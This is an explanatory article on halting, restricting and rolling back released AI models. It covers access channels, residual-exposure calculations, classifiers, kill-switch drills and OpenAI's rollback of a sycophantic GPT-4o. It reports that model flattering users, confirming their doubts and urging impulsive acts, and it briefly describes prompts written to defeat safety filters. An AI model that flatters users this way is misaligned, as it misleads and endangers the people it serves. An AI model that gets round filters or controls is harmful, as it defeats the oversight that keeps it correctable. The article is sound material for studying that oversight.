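# Reversibility of AI deployment and the limits of halting a released model

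## What it means to halt a released model

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer, a picture or a piece of software. A developer releases a model when it lets people outside the company use it. A *halt* is an order or decision to make a released model unavailable, in whole or in part, and a *pause power* is the authority to order a halt, whoever holds it. Developers have always had this power over models they run themselves. Governments have begun to use it too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US developer disabled two of its models for all customers in June 2026, on the day it received a government directive. How much a halt achieves depends on where the model is, who else has a copy, and what people have built on it.

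### From a user to a model and back

A trained model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others, and anyone who has a copy and the necessary hardware can run the model. For large models, the hardware is expensive enough to be an obstacle. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in all. Small models run on a personal computer.

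A *hosted model* runs on servers controlled by its developer, or by a cloud company under contract, so people can use it without getting a copy. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a range of access levels. They run from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and API access, to permission to retrain the model on the developer's servers, and then to downloadable weights, with or without the training data and code. For a halt, the most important step on this scale is from letting customers adapt a model on the developer's servers to letting them download it.

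The two categories can overlap. Some companies run open-weight models for customers who do not own the hardware, and many programmers used Llama 3.1 this way. Shutting down such a service ends access through it, but every downloaded copy still works.

Many people use a hosted model without knowing it. Suppose a traveller opens the help window on an airline's website and asks to move a flight to Friday. The airline is an *integrator*, a company that builds a model into its own product or resells access to it. Its server adds the booking details and some instructions to the traveller's question and sends everything to the model's developer through an *API*, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a hosted model. The request includes a key that identifies the airline's account. The developer's servers check the key, run the model on the text and send back an answer.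 The answer appears in the help window under the airline's name, so the traveller may never learn which model wrote it. The developer may also not know who the traveller is.

To halt the model, the developer refuses the airline's key, which Solaiman and colleagues note it can do at any time. If the airline has a *fallback model*, which takes over requests when another model is halted or blocked, the traveller's help window keeps working, perhaps a little worse; otherwise it fails. If the airline had instead downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, the developer would have had no key to refuse.

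Developers can limit how many people a halt would have to reach by using *staged access*, which means releasing a model to successively larger groups and deciding before each step whether to proceed. This gives them a chance to find faults while few people are using the model. A stage is reversible only as long as the people in it do not receive the weights.

### Ending access, removing a capability, undoing effects

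Someone who wants a dangerous model "off the market" may be hoping to end all access to it, to stop people from doing what it made possible, or to undo the harm it has done. A halt can end access without removing the capability or undoing the harm.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal on how developers should respond to dangerous models, describes a hypothetical Company C that offers a hosted model behind careful filters. Somebody leaks the weights of a rival's model, and people use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters. Company C's model starts to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the model on for vetted customers, decides that attackers could break into those accounts, and removes all access. Nobody outside the company can now get an answer from its model,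 but the leaked model is still in circulation with all its abilities, and anyone who asked about rabies still has the reply.

A developer can end access to a model by degrees. It can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter outputs, withdraw a feature or forbid a use. O'Brien and colleagues put full shutdown at the far end of this range, and shutdown itself can mean anything from taking the model off the market to destroying it. Destroying a model removes one set of weights, but other developers may have models with the same capability.

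Anthropic made this objection to the June order. It understood that the government had learned of a way around one model's safeguards that let users find software flaws, and it replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws too. The order hurt Anthropic's business, so its account of the facts may be biased. But its reasoning holds wherever rivals are close behind, as they usually are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. Halting one leading model would therefore keep its general level of ability from the public for some months.

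Those months can still be useful. Benchmark averages are also a poor measure of any single dangerous skill, because one model may be much further ahead in that skill than in its overall score. In the invented case, Company C uses the time to train its detection systems against the leaked model, then restores service. A halt meant only to allow time for a repair can succeed completely even if it removes no capability from the world.

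Effects that a model has already produced are the hardest to undo, because a halt acts only on future requests. Software that the model wrote last month keeps running after the model stops. Ending access still prevents most future damage when harm grows with volume, as with mass-produced scams or bad advice to many people. But if a single answer is enough to cause harm, as with the rabies process, a halt cannot stop anyone who already has that answer.

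### The precedent in clinical trials

O'Brien and colleagues point to the emergency stops common in engineering and finance, such as those in nuclear reactors, stock markets and lifts. Clinical trials are a closer precedent than a reactor, which sits in one place, because a trial can be paused when many people are already using a treatment and evidence about it is still coming in.

The *sponsor* of a trial, usually a drug company or a public institute, can appoint a data and safety monitoring board, also called a data monitoring committee. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes such a board as a group of experts, independent of the sponsor, who periodically review the accumulating results and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The idea goes back to 1967, when outside advisers to the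 US National Heart Institute proposed formal committees of this kind because they thought people who had designed and run a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. The board is often the only body that sees which participants received the drug and how they fared. It usually needs less proof to stop a trial for harm than for success, and it can recommend suspending treatment until an uncertainty clears up, which is a pause in the strict sense.

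The board can only recommend these steps, and the sponsor makes the final decision. A recommendation has force because the sponsor can carry it out, and US law requires sponsors to keep that ability. Under *Review of ongoing investigations*, a section of the federal regulations published in the eCFR, a sponsor that finds an unreasonable and significant risk must end the affected studies within five working days. It must also notify the FDA, the ethics boards and every investigator who has ever taken part, and account for all outstanding stocks of the drug. Investigators, the doctors who run the trial at each site, must record the dates, quantities and participants' use of the drug, and return what is left when the trial ends (Casemine, *21 CFR 312.62*, 2016).

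So the sponsor controls the supply, and somebody in the trial knows every participant. Stopping the trial does not undo a dose that a patient has already taken, but it prevents further exposure and, because the unused drug goes back to the sponsor, nearly removes the drug from the world.

A hosted model meets the supply condition better than a drug does. The model stays on the server, so the developer has no stock to recall and doesn't have to wait five days. However, O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care when another company has access to the weights, since the developer then needs that company's cooperation to switch the model off.

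The condition that somebody knows every participant is only partly met. A developer knows its account holders, but the travellers using the airline's help window are the airline's customers, and O'Brien and colleagues expect such second-order users to be hard to identify unless integrators check identities and share data. The developer can still cut off all the travellers at once by refusing the airline's key, but not knowing who they are makes it much harder to warn them or find out who has already received a harmful answer.

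A trial also has a control group. The FDA points out that when an event such as a heart attack would occur in some participants anyway, only a comparison of treated and untreated groups can show whether the drug makes it more frequent. Fraud and malicious software also occur without the model, but an ordinary release has no untreated group. A board that watched a hosted model would therefore see misuse in the records but could not tell how much the model had added.

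A trial also grows slowly enough for its board to follow. The FDA's draft warns that a board may be of little value when enrolment finishes quickly, and suggests that short trials that need a board pause before each dose increase. A model can reach a very large public before anyone has reviewed much evidence. Anthropic said the model it disabled in June had hundreds of millions of users. Staged access is the nearest equivalent to pausing before a higher dose.

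People may also depend on a released model in a way they do not depend on an experimental drug. The drug is not yet anyone's standard treatment, so withdrawing it leaves few people outside the trial worse off. Some early AI halts were similar. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect dependence to become a bigger problem as more people adopt a model and put it to more sensitive uses.

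A model with published weights fails both the supply condition and the condition that participants are known. It resembles a drug that anyone with one pill could copy for free, in private and without a record. Download sites can remove their copies, which deters casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* nobody can withdraw every copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle course on openness, says open-weight models "come with no undo button". The copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest. A monitoring board could still study a published model and warn people about it, but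 no sponsor could act on a recommendation to stop.

### How exposure escapes

A model or its abilities can stay in use despite a halt in four ways. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies keep running wherever people have stored them, and so do the *derivative models* that others make by further training, merging or compressing those copies. *Distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), transfers part of a hosted model's ability to models that its developer does not control. When other companies have integrated the model into their products, each of them has to find it, replace it and test the replacement. Finally, when users depend on the model, the people who order the halt may delay it, narrow it or lift it early.

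Halting a released model can harm others as well as the party that orders it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break customers' applications, drive them to less cautious competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Anyone designing or judging a pause power needs to know how much of a model's use it can stop, how quickly, and whom the halt could harm.

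## Listing where a model is in use and what a halt would leave

Anyone who orders a halt first needs a list of the places where people use the model. The closest thing to an official template is the European Commission's set of nine examples of how a developer places a model on the market under the EU's AI Act, which the Commission enforces against makers of general-purpose models. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists them: a software library, an API, a public repository, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own machines, a web chatbot, a phone app, and internal use that the developer needs in order to serve others.

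The Commission's examples cover only ways to release a model, because it wanted to fix when legal duties begin. An inventory for a halt also has to cover the products that other companies built on the model, the models that people made from it, and the answers and software it has already produced. The table below sorts all of these by who can switch them off. *Cloud resale* means that a cloud company sells access to the model through its own customer accounts. A *private installation* is a copy that runs under contract on a customer's own machines or closed network. The times are rough and assume that the developer has prepared.

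| Channel | Who holds the switch | Time to stop | How to check | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Minutes to hours | Server logs | Internal use, unless the order covers it |
| Direct API | Developer, by refusing keys | Minutes to hours | Test requests, server logs | Customers whom the order exempts |
| Cloud resale | Cloud company | Hours to days | Test requests in each region, usage records | Accounts or regions that the company missed |
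| Integrators' products | Developer or cloud company for the model, integrator for the product | As fast as the channel underneath | Integrator's settings and bills | The product, broken or on a fallback model |
| Private installations | Customer | Weeks to months | Inspection, or the customer's certificate | Exempt and overlooked copies |
| Downloaded weights | Every holder | Never complete | No full check exists | Every copy that a holder keeps |
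| Derivative models | Every holder | Never complete | Tests of ancestry on models that come to light | Models under other names |
| Effects already produced | Whoever has the output | A halt does not reach them | Logs of past requests | All of them |

### Checking that a channel is off

Hosted channels stop fastest, but outsiders still have trouble checking that they have stopped. After a halt, an API request using the model's version name should return an error. A chat window doesn't provide this evidence because, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, the model underneath an interface can change without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers a checklist for judging how openly developers report changes to released models. It covers whether a provider discloses which API version its chatbot runs and whether old and new versions stay available together during a transition. If both stay available,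 the inventory needs a separate set of rows for each version.

When a model is offered through cloud companies or integrators, the regulator has to rely on what those companies report as well as on the developer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on models in use. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis at a major provider, but Ansari finds that this readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the model. The threats Ansari lists include a company lying about which model it is running. If an integrator's product still works after a halt, that doesn't show whether the halted model is still in use, because the product may have switched to a fallback model or may be reaching the halted model through a cloud reseller.

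The fullest public record for private installations comes from the Pentagon. Anthropic had insisted on contract limits against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned its products from defence work on 27 February 2026 and allowed six months to remove them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline later moved from late August to 29 September. The Air Force Research Laboratory formally notified its contractors on 9 July, more than four months after the ban was announced, though some had heard earlier. They had until 1 August to find and report every use of the products, and until 1 September to remove them.

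A large part of the work was finding where Anthropic's model, Claude, was in use. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know which of its applications depend on Claude. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that most vendors would struggle to certify their entire supply chain (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Even open-source code that originated at Anthropic might count against them.

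Removal was slow too. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief digital officer said in mid-March that just starting the move would take more than a month. On 10 September, 195 days after the ban, the under secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that all work on Maven, Palantir's data-analysis platform, had moved months before.

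The department confirmed in early October that it had stopped. But hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), a Russian-language account of the BBC's reporting, cites former service members and contractors who said that Claude had been in active use for data analysis the week before. Both accounts could be true if that use was outside Maven, but an outsider cannot tell. The six-month allowance makes the case a poor guide to how fast an emergency order would work, though it does suggest that a customer who starts without an inventory will need far more than a few days.

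*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European data-protection rules, treats weights shared with a known partner as a release that nobody can withdraw, just like weights on a public site. This is too pessimistic for a partner who cooperates and allows inspection, but it is a sound planning assumption because the partner controls whether its copy is shut down.

When a model is available for public download, there is not even a list of partners. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against publishing the weights of the most capable models, notes that a holder can alter a copy and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Solaiman and colleagues mention USB sticks as one way to share models.

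Very large models are a partial exception. The NTIA, a US government agency that has reported on open weights, notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A legal demand to take a model down is more likely to succeed there than on a private computer.

### Calculating what remains

*Residual exposure* is the share of a model's use that continues at a given time after someone orders a halt. It is a sum over the channels:

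$$R(t)=\sum_i e_i\,\bigl(1-w_i(t)\bigr)$$

Here $e_i$ is channel $i$'s share of the model's use just before the order, and $w_i(t)$ is the part of that channel's use that the halt has withdrawn by time $t$. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a developer hosts a model and has also published its weights.

| Channel | Share of use | Withdrawn | Left after an hour | Left after a day | Left after 30 days |
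|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own app | 50% | All within an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct API | 20% | All within an hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud resale | 15% | All within a day | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Private installations | 5% | 90% after 30 days | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Derivatives of the published weights | 10% | Never | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Residual exposure** | | | **30%** | **15%** | **10.5%** |

Integrators' products have no separate row because their requests arrive through the API or a cloud company and would be counted twice. For simplicity, the last row includes unmodified downloads. Effects already produced have no row either, because they result from past use and are no longer part of the model's traffic.

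The *withdrawable share* is the share of use that a halt can end. In the example it is 90%, provided that the last private installations are eventually removed. Work on the hosted channels affects how fast total use falls, but the last row limits how far it can fall.

The 30-day figure for private installations is optimistic by the Pentagon's standard. If customers had not begun to move after a month, residual exposure on day 30 would still be 15%, and it would fall to 10.5% only after about six months.

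The shares also change, sometimes abruptly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Moonshot could have shut off nearly all use of the model. OpenAI waited 264 days between announcing GPT-2 and publishing its largest version, while Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model. An inventory therefore needs a date and a warning of any planned release that would make it obsolete.

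### Severity, missing counts and substitutes

Residual exposure counts every request equally, though some are far more dangerous than others. Someone who strips the safeguards from one downloaded copy and uses it to plan an attack adds almost nothing to the model's traffic, but may do more harm than a million requests that pass through the developer's filters. A regulator can correct for this by weighting each channel by the harm that an average request might do. If a request to a derivative is 20 times as dangerous as any other, the derivatives account for 200 of 290 units of danger before the halt, and 69% of the danger remains after 30 days.

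The weight of 20 is a guess, and a regulator who chose 2 or 200 would get a very different answer. Ranking channels by danger is still useful without exact weights. In its memo of 6 March, as Alper describes it, the Pentagon told officials to prioritise removing Anthropic's products from systems that support critical missions such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, though those systems may carry little traffic.

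The second problem is that use can't be measured in some channels. A developer can count requests to its own servers and ask cloud companies for their counts, but it receives no data from a model on somebody's laptop. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial remedies. Researchers can test a model to infer which base model it came from, put a watermark into the weights that survives modification, or map the public repositories into a searchable atlas. A determined person can defeat the first two with some effort, and an atlas of public repositories leaves out private copies. These methods also don't measure how much a model is used, which the formula requires. A derivative with a thousand downloads may be running in a busy product or not running at all.

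An inventory should give a range for a channel the developer cannot measure. Suppose the measured channels in the example handle 90 units of traffic and the derivatives handle between 2 and 40. Residual exposure after 30 days is then between 3% and 31%. The developer cannot narrow that range by improving its own systems.

Substitutes, which can keep a capability available after a halt, also need a place in the calculation. Let $z(t)$ be the part of the displaced use that has moved to an equally capable model by time $t$. The share of the original use that continues, on any model, is then

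$$C(t)=R(t)+z(t)\,\bigl(1-R(t)\bigr)$$

If 10% of displaced use has moved to competitors after an hour, 40% after a day and 80% after 30 days, $C$ rises from 37% to 49% to 82%, even as residual exposure falls. The halt improves safety most in its first hours, before most of that use has moved.

| Invented example, recalculated | After an hour | After a day | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual exposure, as first calculated | 30% | 15% | 10.5% |
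| Requests to derivatives 20 times as dangerous | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| Use of derivatives uncertain | 24–46% | 8–35% | 3–31% |
| Use that continues on any model | 37% | 49% | 82% |

How much substitutes matter depends on the skill. For general office work, $z$ may soon be close to one. For a rare and dangerous skill that no rival model has, it may stay near zero, in which case the halt removes the capability for everyone except those with a copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives an example of how quickly the availability of substitutes can change. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it, which shortened any delay that an American laboratory could impose by holding back its own model.

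The NTIA's test for restrictions on open weights is how much a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. But the agency warns against concluding that an unsafe open model is fine to distribute because equally unsafe ones already exist. The same caution applies to halting a model, because if every developer used the others' unsafe models as a reason not to halt, no model would be withdrawn.

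### What a regulator or auditor should ask to see

The first document to ask for is a dated inventory with rows for each model version and the name of a person who can act on each switch. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four milestones for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of weights, and when a particular kind of user can run it. The last one matters because a small hospital may be unable to run a model that a national laboratory has been using for months. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer's response plan should cover partner companies that have the weights and the companies that supply the computing power. They also want contracts to state that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model.

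Measured shutdown times are better evidence than promised ones. A developer can rehearse a halt on a retired model version, or on a small part of its traffic, and record when the last request got an answer in each channel. Those records supply $w_i(t)$ for the hosted rows. Evidence for the other rows should come, where possible, from someone other than the party doing the removal. The Pentagon, by contrast, relied on contractors to report their own use through an online form and certify that they had complied. An auditor could inspect a sample of installations and compare the certificates with cloud bills.

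The auditor should also see a list of exemptions. The Pentagon's March memo allowed use to continue past the deadline where an activity was critical to national security and had no viable alternative. Each exemption adds to residual exposure for as long as it lasts, so it needs an expiry date and an owner. For channels where use isn't metered, the developer should give a range and explain how it arrived at both ends. The developer should also name the other models that have each dangerous capability that might justify a halt.

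In the EU, such an inventory could accompany documents the European Commission already receives, such as reports of serious incidents and the Model Reports that developers write under its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The best time to ask for the inventory is before a developer publishes any weights. The NTIA observes that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model may appear only after its release. By then, the largest permanent row in the table may already be fixed.

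## Switching off or rolling back a model its developer runs

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop it without anyone else's cooperation. It can also restrict the model without stopping it, which is often enough. In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues listed twenty ways to restrict a released model, drawing heavily on an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and developers have since adopted many of them. The 2023 paper mentions *rollback*, which means replacing a model version with an earlier one, only in passing, without listing it separately. OpenAI has since used rollback to withdraw a faulty version of ChatGPT's default model.

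### Choosing how much to switch off

The mildest measure is to refuse one category of request, such as questions about making a virus more contagious. The developer adds a *classifier*, usually a smaller model, which estimates the probability that each request or answer belongs to the forbidden category and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The developer needs three things in advance: a written definition of the category, a classifier tested on both harmless and dangerous examples, and a threshold that staff can change without releasing a new model. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) include classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

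Blocking a category of requests leaves other users alone, but classifiers make mistakes, and most of the requests they block may be harmless. Suppose 10 million requests arrive in a day and 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests, miss five, and block about 50,000 harmless ones.

Passing flagged requests to a fallback model reduces the harm of wrongly flagging a request, because a user with a harmless question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. When Anthropic blocked requests to its model Fable 5, it sent them to an older model. The fallback must lack the dangerous skill, accept requests in the same format, and have enough servers for the extra traffic. For customers whose work affects people's safety, O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks before any incident.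 In some cases the right fallback is a human operator.

Rate limits suit harm that grows with volume. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests its customers may send per hour. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists later find that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, then lifts it again several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking. To do this, a company must meter each account and draw up the list of exceptions in advance. People can get round a limit by opening more accounts, so it helps to look for patterns of misuse across accounts, as OpenAI does using AI agents and staff.

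A developer can also remove a single feature. It might stop the model from browsing the web, reduce how much text it can consider at once, or stop customers from retraining it. Each feature needs its own switch and a record of who relies on it. Removing tools is especially useful with *agents*, models that act through other software. An agent without its email tool can still draft a message but cannot send it. Removing a skill from the model itself is harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the usual method, training on human feedback, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

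When an ability is useful to some people but dangerous if others have it, the developer can bar known offenders or admit only people it has approved. OpenAI restricts its cyber-defence programme, Daybreak, and its life-sciences model, Rosalind, to vetted users. Vetting takes time, so the developer has to do it before an emergency. It can then keep serving approved users while closing the model to everyone else, provided that attackers cannot take over approved users' accounts.

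Rolling back to an earlier version is suitable when an update introduced the fault. The developer must have kept that version in working order, with servers ready to run it. Users keep a familiar service while engineers look for the cause. But the earlier version may have the same flaw. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing older versions too when it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem. Rolling back can also undo any security fixes in the update, unless engineers add them to the earlier version.

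A full shutdown makes sense when nobody can tell which requests are dangerous, or when attackers break the filters faster than the developer can fix them. It requires someone who can order it at any hour, a way to warn customers, and fallbacks for anyone who would be in danger without the service. The list from 2023 also includes cutting power to the machines and keeping the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return. Destroying the model is a poor first step because it removes the developer's best means of investigating the fault and leaves nothing to restore if the alarm turns out to be false.

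A developer's first response to a fault should depend on how much harm the fault could do. When a single answer could do great harm, it is safer to shut the model down first and restore access in steps as evidence comes in, while a merely embarrassing fault can be handled with a filter at first. O'Brien and colleagues would trigger some measures automatically, where failures spread quickly or the developer has committed itself to a threshold. They would also keep manual controls for dangers that the monitoring misses and for decisions that need careful thought.

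### The withdrawal of an over-flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI updated the model regularly, training it first on examples of good answers and then with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, a set of signals scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

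People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a new training signal based on user ratings and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model became *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users, and it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

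| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | All of ChatGPT has the update |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI sees that the model is not behaving as it expected; late that night it changes the model's instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts the rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version by morning, with paying users to follow that day; OpenAI publishes a first account |
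| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second, fuller account |

The split between free and paying users comes from a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much weight on short-term feedback and gave little explanation of how the company had missed it. The second account described the failed checks in detail.

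OpenAI noticed the fault by watching early use and reading user feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. In both of its accounts, OpenAI is explaining its own mistake, and neither gives the number of complaints it received before staff acted.

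Before the release, automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

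The trial failed because it measured whether users liked the answers, which does not reveal flattery if users enjoy it. A longer or larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a release even without exact measurements, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

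The timetable also suggests where a faster response would have helped. The length of time for which a fault reaches users is

$$T = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{execute}}$$

With GPT-4o, it took about three days from the start of the release to detect the problem, most of another day to decide on and prepare the rollback, and one more day to carry it out. An instant rollback would have shortened this by roughly a day, whereas a good sycophancy test before the release could have avoided all five days.

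While it prepared the rollback, OpenAI changed the model's *system prompt* late on Sunday. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and editing it is much quicker than loading another version of the model onto the servers and moving traffic to it. OpenAI says the new instructions reduced much of the harm, but it still replaced the model. It spread the replacement over 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A pause power could allow for this kind of staged response by setting a short deadline for the first reduction in harm and a longer one for complete withdrawal.

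### Testing a halt before it is needed

A developer can make a rollback less likely, and easier to carry out, by first sending a small share of traffic to the new version, which is called a canary release. The old version still serves everyone else, so staff can compare the two under the same conditions and move the trial users back if something goes wrong.

The difficult part is deciding what result would justify going further. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule for agents that change their own settings, and much of it would work for any model update. The developer first freezes the new version, then tests it on fresh examples that nobody used to build it. Let $\Delta_r$ be the new version's average score on measure $r$ minus the comparison version's score, with all scores between 0 and 1. The update passes only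 if

$$\Delta_r \ge \delta_r \ \text{ for at least one main goal}, \qquad \Delta_r \ge -\epsilon_r \ \text{ for every protected ability}$$

Here $\delta_r$ is the smallest improvement worth having and $\epsilon_r$ is the largest loss the developer will tolerate. Staff must set both numbers before they see any results. The update must also meet absolute requirements, such as limits on which tools it may use, and no improvement elsewhere can make up for breaking one. The trial release begins only after that.

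The GPT-4o update could have failed such a test only if OpenAI had a protected measure of honesty or independence, and it had none. Lonkar's rule also requires many samples. Suppose a new version scores the same as the old one in testing, and the developer wants 95% confidence that a protected score has not really fallen by more than 0.05. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the bound on chance variation that Lonkar uses, the developer needs about 2,400 paired comparisons for that measure alone. The developer also needs further samples to check that the automatic grader agrees with a more trusted one. Lonkar tried the method only in a statistical simulation, not on a working agent.

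If each update is allowed to be 0.02 worse than its predecessor on a protected ability, five updates in a row could lose 0.10 without failing a test. Lonkar therefore compares protected abilities with a fixed reference version, and limits the total loss when a developer replaces the reference. A version kept for rollback can also serve as the reference.

Keeping an earlier version to roll back to means keeping more than its weights. Lonkar describes an agent as a combination of model, prompts, stored memory, tools, control software and rules, any of which can change what the agent does. If a developer restores last month's weights but leaves this month's system prompt, which refers to a tool the old version was not trained to use, the rollback may create a new fault. Memory needs particular care because stored notes about a user can survive a return to older weights, and OpenAI found that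 in some cases ChatGPT's notes made the sycophancy worse. A usable earlier version therefore includes the complete set of settings, and the developer has recently run it on real servers.

Drills test both the people and the stopping mechanism. They should time detection, decision and execution separately, because a fast switch doesn't help if nobody is available to use it. Some drills should come without warning, and some should happen while another system is down. Large models run in data centres around the world that engineers designed to keep working when one part fails, so a drill in one region is weak evidence about the others. In September 2026, California's governor ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

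The same article shows why an untested mechanism deserves little trust. One of OpenAI's training runs should have stopped automatically when monitoring found a problem, but it continued until staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that the company says can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The figure applies to OpenAI's own research work, such as training and evaluation, not to ChatGPT. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring system sends the identification number of a suspect job to Control Room. When the job next asks the model for output, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay can reach 35 seconds because servers keep a temporary copy of each permission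 instead of looking it up every time.

The servers themselves refuse the jobs, so the stop works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails or is tampered with, the servers refuse all jobs under its control until it recovers. This is a sensible rule for research, where an interruption mostly loses the company time and money. On a public service, the same rule could cut off hospitals and emergency services when the control system fails. A developer could reduce that risk by sending these users' requests to a fallback model through a route that does not depend on the control system. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI as saying that its public services run on a more centralised system with its own procedures for taking models down, but gives no stopping time for them.

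A few successful drills are weak evidence that a shutdown or rollback will work in an emergency. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 drills without a failure, and even that figure holds only if a real emergency resembles the drills. Frequent automatic tests on a small share of traffic can provide that many trials. Full rehearsals, run less often, are better for checking whether the person with authority to order a shutdown or rollback can be reached.

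The developer also needs to rehearse restoring service, because the server software may have changed during the halt and users may all reconnect at once. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, Company C tests its repaired model before restoring service, possibly with outsiders certifying the results. Agreeing in advance on a written condition for lifting a halt also makes it harder for commercial pressure to determine the restart date.

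### Effects that outlast a halt

Rollback, like any other halt, affects only future requests. Lonkar writes that it "restores configuration but cannot reverse irreversible external actions". Past effects differ in how hard they are to repair and in what records someone must have kept to repair them.

The effects of a model's answers are often the hardest to trace because they depend on what readers did with them. The rollback on Tuesday did not help someone who had resigned on Saturday because ChatGPT praised the plan. Old answers may also influence the restored model. When a user continues an old conversation, the model receives the earlier exchanges as input, including any flattery, and may keep flattering the user. A developer can search its logs for affected conversations and warn the account holders.

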